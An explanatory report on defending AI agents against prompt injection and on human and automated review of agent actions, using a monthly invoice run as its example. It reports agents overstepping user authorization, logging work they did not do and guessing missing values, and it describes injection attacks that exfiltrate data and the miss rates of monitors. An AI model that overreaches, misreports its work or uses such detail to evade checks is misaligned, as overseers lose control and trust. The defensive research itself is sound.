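In Chrome, Google keeps the ordinary agent, which reads pages and decides what to do as it goes, and adds checks around it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each proposed action. The critic receives the user's goal and a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic rejects it and the agent must replan. After repeated rejections, the agent can return control to the user.

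Like the automated check in Claude Cowork, the critic could stop an email to a stranger but would probably miss a wrong amount, because it doesn't have access to the invoice. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks the critic stops.

Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version, in December 2025, tracked only the second list. A fixed check restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can contain private data.

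Mozilla added stricter limits to Tabstack, its service for running browser agents, after researchers at the browser company Brave reported an attack in May 2026 in which a page led the agent to copy the user's conversation into a form on another site and submit it. According to Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents*, the agent can still use search boxes and date pickers, but software stops it from filling in free-text or sensitive fields on its own. Even a search form can send data only to the site the agent is already on. Developers can exempt sites they trust.

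For the invoices, a company could set limits for each stage:

| Stage | May read | May change | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | The eight portals | Search and date filters | Only to the portal that is open |
| Spreadsheet | Typed invoice fields and October's budget | The November sheet | None |
| Memo | Typed fields and the calculated differences | One draft | None until the employee sends the memo |

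PromptArmor advises administrators to limit web functions. Without them, the workbook couldn't fetch exchange rates, so the company would have to supply those separately. If the company took on a ninth supplier, someone would have to add its portal to the list.

Most of the designs share these inconveniences. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose patterns deliberately keep agents from solving arbitrary tasks. These limits suit the monthly invoice run better than an open-ended request to research suppliers, because the invoice run's websites and fields are known in advance.

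### Security and lost usefulness in tests

The original CaMeL evaluation used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure than the other defenses tested, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues report that two attacks succeeded. One used a document that the agent was supposed to follow when making a payment, a case CaMeL's designers had excluded from the protection they promised. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted a hotel review.

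The reruns by Garby and colleagues show a larger drop in task completion for banking. Without security policies, CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71 percent with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5 percent with either model and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Many tasks require acting on untrusted data, such as paying the bill in a file, which a strict policy forbids.

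The policies weren't needed to stop most of the attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack required an action that the plan for the task would never include. For example, a plan to summarize recent transactions contains no payment. A fixed plan is therefore most useful when the task includes few powerful actions.

Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, in which the plan can mark particular untrusted data as acceptable for an action. It completed 65 to 75 percent of the tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The real and false payment details would have had the same source, so the agent couldn't use provenance to tell them apart.

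Peters-Gill and colleagues tested chains of agents on a version of AgentDojo. In the table, "CaMeL with two channels" means their method of separating instructions from data at each handoff:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with two channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
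| Claude Fable 5, excluding refused tasks | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

With two channels, no attack succeeded against any model. Protecting each agent separately had already reduced the average success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, and the attacks that still succeeded all used boundary laundering. The stronger models lost much less usefulness than GPT-4.1.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without the design, so adding the design lowered its task completion rate by about 21 percentage points with no measured gain in security. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model. Whether the design's guarantee is worth the loss in completed tasks depends on what the agent can do. The loss is easier to justify for an agent that makes payments than for one that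 saves a draft.

Fixed plans can also make ordinary silent errors worse. Peters-Gill and colleagues found cases where an agent couldn't get data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one instead, and the coordinator's program kept running. In the invoice task, this could put October's amount in the November sheet. A typed handoff that requires a November date would prevent this, provided the reader reports the actual date on the invoice.

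The *SPIDES* tests assume a stronger attacker, who controls a model's output whenever it has read untrusted content. The system hides untrusted and confidential parts of a page and tracks what the agent has seen. With five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, it blocked all the attacks and completed 67 to 86 percent of the harmless tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.6 to 6.8 percent of the time against the typed answers of Nikolić and colleagues, because a false value could still influence what the agent did next.

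*SPIDES* depends on website operators to label which parts of their pages are trustworthy and who may read them. A company can't assume that all eight of its vendors will add these labels. The system also treats a portal's private invoices as public if the portal is missing from the user's list of trusted sites.

### Where a person has to confirm

These designs still involve people, usually at a particular crossing:

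| Design | Crossing that needs confirmation | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Typed answers, Nikolić and colleagues | Free text passes from the reader to the acting agent | Whether the text contains an instruction |
| CaMeL | Untrusted data reaches a sensitive action | Whether the recipient or other detail is right |
| *SPIDES* | Untrusted data influences an action on a trusted site, or private data may go to an unauthorized one | Whether the action or transfer is intended |
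| Chrome | The agent enters a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, pays or sends a message | Whether the step belongs to the task |
| Tabstack | Data the agent entered leaves through a form | Whether the site should receive that data |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that software should request approval only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy. In the tests by Zverev and colleagues, *SPIDES* needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. Their simulated user always recognized unsafe requests, so the tests don't show how often a real person would approve one by mistake. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) finds that human approval helps only behind a fixed software check, and that approval becomes less effective when too many requests tire the reviewer.

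Google (2026) is more cautious, advising developers of browser agents to assume that a website's tool changes something unless its description clearly says otherwise, and to ask for confirmation as needed.

These designs don't replace the handoff review of the 24 rows, because none of the crossings in the table reliably covers an amount that passes from an invoice to a cell. Before the email goes out, the software can check the recipient's address against the staff directory and ask the employee only if there's no match.

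## Experiments on what human reviewers notice and miss

An employee who compares 24 amounts with their invoices may still not notice that one of them is wrong. In experiments, people have missed much more conspicuous problems, and the share they caught varied widely with the task. None of these experiments tested the invoice review, but several used tasks similar to parts of it.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

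The largest experiment is Anthropic's, from August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

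The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), and Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The automated check stopped 800 commands that a person approved, and people stopped six that the check let through. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. People caught about 15 percent of the commands that the check caught but only 5 percent of the 116 it missed, so a person clicking through the same prompts would be a weak backup for the check.

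The drop from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with approval fatigue. Some of it could also reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who approve quickly may get there sooner.

The totals warrant caution because the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment and might read more carefully when the files are theirs. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check, and it published the result when announcing that the check would become the default. It gives no false alarm rate for this experiment (the share of harmless actions that people or the check blocked). That rate matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

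The commands were also dangerous on their face, which a misread amount is not, so neither percentage applies to the invoice review.

Other research also finds that frequent prompts lead to careless approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, actions went ahead without a prompt, in some cases because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving more than growing trust.

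Reducing the number of prompts doesn't solve this by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action themselves, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

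The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who used them had a block rate for unrequested actions about 20 percentage points lower than those who approved each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Not every approval was necessarily an oversight, since some participants may have liked the extra help.

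Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60 percent of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that 7 of Yan's 18 actions were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Bad actions would also be rare in a normal invoice run, so the lower figure probably better predicts how people would treat approval prompts in one.

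### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can't judge an action if the evidence is outside the approval request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example close to the invoice task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. An instruction planted in a vendor note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks for permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

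The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four displays. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in scenarios involving email, documents and purchasing.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
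| Also the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display stated in words that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and linked that statement to the events behind it. It left the judgment to the reviewer.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from organizing it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on how several steps connected, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

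The statements in the study were also always correct, but the software that would have to produce them detected 89.2 percent of the violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it. A reviewer who had come to rely on the statements might do worse on the violations the software missed than someone reading a plain log.

### Long records that look reasonable

Many agents keep a trace, which records their plan and actions, often with screenshots. In principle, a reviewer can find any mistake in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each. The participants all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a browser.

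In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They had the agent add a pizza to a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could change the plan and take over the browser, but one of nine completed pizza orders was still wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

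In the most common aquarium error, which resembles a portal failing to load, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one and continued the calculation. This happened to six participants. Three noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items when the browser had added only two. A trace is partly the agent's own account of its work, so checking an answer against it can repeat the agent's mistake.

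Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the checklist. Each display had its own tasks, and some tasks may have had errors that were easier to spot.

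People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. When the steps are sensible, a reviewer can miss a mistake in carrying out one of them. "Open the portal, find the newest invoice, copy the total" is a good process, but an agent following it can still return the wrong total, such as 1,840.00. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work to explain why people accept plausible output that is wrong. People feel equally sure of a quick judgment whether it is right or wrong, so they seldom feel a need to check it.

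The third study compared the standard trace with a redesign that combined the checklist with highlighted text and screenshots. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Standard trace | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
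| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign made reviewers somewhat faster, mainly when they found an error. It had no meaningful effect on accuracy, since the difference was two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra right judgments came from accepting correct answers. Reviewers also became more confident, and the increase was largest among those who were wrong.

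With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The rise in misplaced confidence plausibly came from the checklist, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared by hand from the agent's own trace. If the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green check mark beside it.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an Excel agent that stops after each step and shows an explanation, the formula and the cells it affects. Sixteen people used it and an ordinary agent on financial tasks. With the new agent, they met 53 percent of the requirements and found an average of 2.12 issues per session, compared with 50 percent and 1.75 with the ordinary one. They also understood the work better and trusted the new agent more. But only six used the formula display, and one felt less need to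 check thoroughly because of that trust.

### Correcting a plausible plan

A plan is much shorter than a trace, and people can change it before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether letting people edit the plan helps. The researchers divided 248 people into four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could supervise its actions, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. The agent's original plans were sound for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

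Participants were poor at telling which plans to trust. When a plan was flawed, only 3 to 27 percent of a group correctly doubted the result, depending on the task and the group. Over all six tasks, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, as often as if they had trusted every plan.

Editing helped with one flawed plan, which combined two currency transactions into a single step. The agent never completed both transactions with the original plan, but it succeeded in 10 to 13 percent of cases when people could edit the plan. People also made sound plans worse. In a task about setting alarms, the agent got the right result 95 percent of the time working alone and 75 percent when people could edit the plan but not supervise the actions.

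| What people could do | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither edit nor supervise | 54% |
| Supervise the actions | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

Supervising the agent's actions clearly helped in only one task, the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who kept the original plan, supervision raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent. They could compare the itinerary with the request, but most still missed the mismatch. Being involved in both stages also made the work more demanding. The agent used GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a current one would make fewer mistakes, but the finding about plausible plans concerns the people reviewing them.

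*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning feature for Excel at Microsoft, which has since released a version of it. Twenty-four people each did one task, such as creating a personal budget, with the feature and another without it. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan they saw. The finished workbooks were similar with and without the feature, though people preferred having it.

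Most of the benefit seems to have come from the questions the agent asked before it wrote the plan. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and these answers supplied 44 percent of all the requirements they expressed. The tasks were open-ended and had no planted errors, so the study doesn't show whether planning helps people catch mistakes. It does suggest that the agent in the invoice task could usefully start by asking whether the company budgets by invoice date or payment date. The employee can answer that question more reliably than they can spot the wrong assumption in a tidy plan.

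### Searching a spreadsheet for errors

Researchers studied how well people check spreadsheets long before AI agents existed. In a typical experiment, they plant errors in a workbook and count how many each person finds. Panko reports an average detection rate of 60 percent across nine such experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total. Detection rates varied widely between errors. In one study of experienced spreadsheet developers, half of the 14 planted errors had detection rates below 40 percent, and three were below 10 percent.

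In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students a workbook on payroll and office expenses that contained 42 planted errors. They asked the participants to correct any errors they found.

| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
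|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Entry that breaks a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Spelling and other minor errors | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All errors | 42 | 72% | 58% |

These rates are much higher than the 13.6 percent for dangerous commands. The participants had no other work to do and knew the workbook contained errors. An employee who reviews the budget every month and usually finds it correct would probably do worse.

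The data entry errors included negative values and numbers stored as text, which a reviewer can recognize without seeing an invoice. A misread amount gives no such sign. The error most like it was in a formula that tested spending against a limit of 7,000, although instructions on the spreadsheet gave the limit as 70,000. The correct number was on the sheet, but reviewers had to think of comparing the two. Only 38 percent of the professionals corrected the formula, compared with 58 percent of the students. The professionals who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds on their first look at the cell.

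Omissions are especially hard to notice, according to Panko. A missing invoice leaves no wrong cell to look at, and the column total is still plausible.

Groups find more errors than individuals. In an experiment by Panko, people working alone found 63 percent of the errors, and teams of three found 83 percent. Bishop and McDaid combined their students' results into every possible group of three and got an average of 81 percent. If people missed errors independently, three reviewers who each find 63 percent would together find about 95 percent, so some errors seem to be hard for everyone to find.

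Thoroughness also seems to matter, since people who looked at more cells corrected more errors. The number of cells they looked at accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in errors corrected. But a thorough inspection is slow. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), students in Panko's experiment took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with only about 20 unique formulas. In software inspection, detection drops sharply after about an hour.

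A colleague often just looks over the sheet to see whether the numbers seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls this a good way to begin but found no evidence that it substantially reduces errors, or even that it catches the most serious ones. A finance director who reads only the memo makes much the same check with less information.

### A handoff review for the 24 invoices

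These findings suggest that the handoff review should give the employee a specific comparison to make, with both values in view, and keep it short enough to finish attentively. For each invoice, the screen could show the amount in the sheet beside a picture of the line it came from:

| Row | Vendor | Amount in the sheet | On the portal | Reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Northgate Hosting | 1,840.00 | Picture of "Total due: 1,480.00" | Up 39% from October |
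| None | Harrow Paper | None | A third November invoice | Portal lists three invoices, sheet has two |
| 15 | Northgate Hosting | 210.00 | Picture of "Total due: 210.00" | None |

Ordinary software should cut the picture from the invoice page. Each picture should also link to the full invoice, because a cropped line might not show that the amount excludes tax or belongs to another month.

The software can put exceptions first, such as low-confidence readings, pages that failed to load, repeated invoice numbers and large changes from October. The second row of the example compares the number of invoices on the portal with the number of rows, which makes an omission visible.

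But a list of exceptions may lead the employee to treat everything else as correct, much as the green check marks seem to have done. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), two programs that look for spreadsheet errors did very poorly compared with human inspectors on 44 spreadsheets. Those programs had no invoices to compare the spreadsheets with, so a check designed for this task could do better. Still, it should label rows without a warning "no warning" and not "verified."

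For the flagged rows, the screen could hide the sheet's amount until the employee types in the number from the picture, so that they have to read the invoice before approving the row. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment in which designs that made people think first reduced their overreliance on AI, although people preferred the less demanding designs. Typing all 24 amounts would soon become tedious, so it makes sense to do this only for the doubtful ones.

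Next, the software can reconcile the totals against a separate figure, such as each vendor's monthly statement, because adding up the same 24 cells again wouldn't show whether the amounts are correct. Northgate's rows would exceed its statement by 360.00, which is divisible by nine, a familiar sign to bookkeepers that someone has swapped two digits. Reconciliation can miss two errors that cancel each other out, and it doesn't catch an overcharge that appears on both the invoice and the vendor's statement.

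With 24 rows, the employee can compare every amount in about eight minutes. At the same speed, 240 rows would take 80 minutes, which is longer than people can inspect carefully in one sitting. The company could split the review among several people, or have the employee check the exceptions and a random sample of the remaining rows.

A random sample is much better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. If the employee checks 24 of 240 rows and only one row is wrong, the sample has a 10 percent chance of including it. If 12 rows are wrong, the chance of including at least one is about 73 percent. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that AI may reduce simple slips but create systematic errors that repeat throughout a spreadsheet. Such errors may cluster by portal, so the sample should include at least one row from each vendor.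 If the employee finds an error, they should check all of that vendor's rows.

Only parts of this design have experimental support:

| Feature | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Evidence beside the item to review | Partly tested. More information reduced unsafe approvals in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but the redesign by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no more errors. Neither tested invoice amounts. |
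| Exceptions first | Inference. The tests of error-finding software are a reason for caution. |
| Typing the amount before seeing the sheet's | Inference from other research on AI-assisted decisions. |
| Reconciled totals and invoice counts | Inference from arithmetic and the evidence that people overlook omissions. |
| A random sample | The chance of including an error is a calculation. Whether the reviewer then notices it is untested here. |
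| A second reviewer | Tested on ordinary spreadsheets, with 83 percent detection for groups of three and 63 percent for individuals. |

A company can measure its own catch rate in the same way as the spreadsheet experiments. The software could occasionally put a known wrong amount in the review copy of the sheet, record whether the reviewer reports it, and restore the correct value before the memo stage begins. Reviewers should know about this, so that they have a reason to expect errors even after months of correct sheets.

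## Automated checks on actions and handoffs

An automated check doesn't tire, so it can take over some of the reviewing that people do badly. How much it can take over depends on the question and on the information the check receives. When the agent is about to enter Northgate's invoice in row 14, there are three separate questions:

| Question | In the invoice task | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
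| Is the action permitted? | Did the employee ask for entries in the November sheet? | The employee's request and the proposed action |
| Is the record well formed? | Does the row have a known vendor, a November date and a new invoice number? | The row, the other rows and the supplier list |
| Is the value true? | Did Northgate bill 1,840.00? | The invoice or another record of the charge |

The built-in checks in the big commercial agents mainly test whether an action is permitted. They may miss a row with the wrong amount, since it can be permitted and well formed.

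### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the check in the company's programming agent:

1. When the agent opens a file or web page, a scanner looks for text that seems intended to take over the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's context. The content still reaches the agent.
2. The agent proposes an action. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no further check. Riskier actions, such as running commands or using outside services, go to a second model.
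3. The second model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
4. If it blocks the action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step. It applies a list of block rules and exceptions, and compares the action with what the user asked for. This answer is final.
5. If the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the model checks the assignment before the work starts. When the sub-agent finishes, the model reviews its actions and, if something looks wrong, attaches a warning to the results.
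6. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, stop the agent and bring the user back. If no user is present, the run ends.

The check on delegated work compares the assignment with the user's original request. This helps against boundary laundering, the problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues found in chains of agents.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the second model to approve an action. It also leaves out the contents of pages and files so that planted text can't reach that model directly. Google's reviewing model in Chrome follows a similar principle. When Anthropic included the explanations and file contents, the check missed more overreaching actions. When it supplied only the commands, the check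 missed the fewest but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

By mid-November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic published error rates for the check in March 2026. The miss rate is the share of bad actions that a check lets through.

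| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning step | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from the ordinary work of Anthropic employees, and the 52 came from sessions in which Claude tried to do more than the user had authorized.

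The reasoning step reviews only actions that the filter has blocked. It can release them but can't block others, so it lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are overreaching. The filter alone would stop about nine of them, along with about 850 harmless actions. With the reasoning step, the check would stop about eight overreaching actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed every block, about one in six would be justified with both steps, but only about one in 90 with the filter alone, and few people would keep reading carefully at that rate.

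Even with a 0.4 percent false alarm rate, an invoice run with 120 checked actions would have a 38 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads only to another attempt.

The 17 percent is about nine actions out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and doesn't consider the check a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode is an improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, or who approve them as readily as most of the 1,053 testers did.

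*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and the reviewer judges only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three.

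In tests, the reviewer missed 9.7 percent of synthetic overreaching actions and denied about 0.9 percent of requests that users had approved. The 0.9 percent counts only requests to leave the sandbox, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4 percent. The denials make up about 0.07 percent of all actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

### Tests by outside companies

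Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve auto mode, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had never received. On those attacks, the improved check caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of the ones the earlier version had caught. Across all attacks in the retest, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

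The result on the unseen attacks suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had worked with. But the announcement doesn't give false alarm rates from before and after the changes, so some of the gain could come from a stricter check. The attacks were also more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so the 7 percent figure is weak evidence of how the check performs on those mistakes.

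Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a check should block a risky change when the agent makes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes the result. Blocking early may stop harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch a problem. In the invoice task, an early block would come at the entry in row 14 and a late one at the email with the memo.

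A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each:

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

Even without auto mode, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack, so this test can't show how much the check adds for them. In Codex, attacks succeeded about 70 percent less often with the reviewer than with full access.

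Repeated attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, so we can count scenarios instead. None of the 72 succeeded in any of its ten attempts, but up to about 4 percent of similar new scenarios could still succeed at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic commissioned the test. It used the versions available on July 17, 2026, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the results don't cover the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

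### More information and more reviewers

A stricter check usually misses fewer dangerous actions but raises more false alarms. Better information can reduce both kinds of error. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs each command in a sandbox first and gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state. The test paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that used the same request and command but had different effects.

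| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On another benchmark, which has 682 tasks, 14.8 percent of tasks ended in harm with auto mode's own check and 10.0 percent when this check replaced it. Both checks ran on an OpenAI model, so the 14.8 percent figure doesn't measure the check that Anthropic's customers use.

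A spreadsheet assistant could work the same way. The software would apply the edit to a copy of the workbook with no internet connection, then report which cells changed and whether the edit tried to contact an outside server. This would help catch formulas that send data out. For row 14, though, the report would show only that the amount column now contains 1,840.00.

Adding a second model as a reviewer is a less certain improvement. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when an action is authorized. A refund, for example, may be allowed while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden once the company withdraws that authority. On 1,215 requests taken from access-control software, the best model made one wrong approval and ten wrong denials. Requiring a second model to approve each request too removed the wrong approval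 but blocked 171 more legitimate requests.

When the researchers in these tests asked for a structured answer, a smaller model gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of 160 requests. The software blocked those requests, so a simple count of prevented actions would count them as successful denials. A company that measures its own check should count failed reviews separately from denials.

### Rules for a well-formed record

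Ordinary code can settle most questions about the form of a record, without a language model. The typed handoff already tests each field of an invoice separately. Other rules compare fields or rows:

| Rule | What it would catch | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every row has a vendor, invoice number, date, amount, currency and link | An amount without a currency | A wrong amount in a filled cell |
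| No two rows have the same vendor and invoice number | NH-2071 entered twice after a restart | The same charge on two different invoices |
| Subtotal plus tax equals the total | 1,840.00, if the invoice lists 1,345.45 plus 134.55 tax | An overcharge that adds up correctly |

The rule about totals can expose a false value because the invoice contains the same information twice. The browser stage in the example passes on only four values, so the company would have to add the subtotal and tax to the handoff to use this rule.

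Required fields can cause errors if the agent guesses a value after a rejection. If the page doesn't state a currency, the currency field should accept "not stated" and the row should go to the employee.

### A gate before writes

The paper *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) presents JevAct, a system for checking customer-service agents that change bookings or help with phone problems. JevAct combines code with a model that judges the conversation. Beforehand, a language model turns the company's written policy into yes-or-no questions and short programs that calculate facts such as dates and amounts.

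When the agent proposes a write, such as canceling a booking, the software checks it against the records. A decision model, which outputs probabilities for fixed answers instead of text, then answers questions about the conversation. An answer counts as no only if the model gives yes a probability of 5 percent or less. If the proposed write fails a check, the software discards it, sends the agent the reason and prompts it for another proposal.

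The agent gets at most two revisions. After that, its next proposal runs without a check, so the gate can't hold up a task forever. Skipping the check may be acceptable for a draft, but the third attempt to send an email or make a payment should go to a person.

The other check covers what the paper calls a hand-off, when the agent transfers the customer to a human or says nothing more can be done. It looks for required steps that the agent skipped, and allows one revision. In the invoice task, a similar check could test whether the agent had retried a portal before reporting it unavailable.

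The paper compares the same agents with and without these checks, counting the tasks they solved in all three of three runs:

| Tasks | Agents that improved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Phone support | 8 of 8 | +6 to +41 percentage points |
| Airline bookings | 4 of 6 | −4 to +10 points |
| General use of software tools | 9 of 9 | +0.1 to +10 points |

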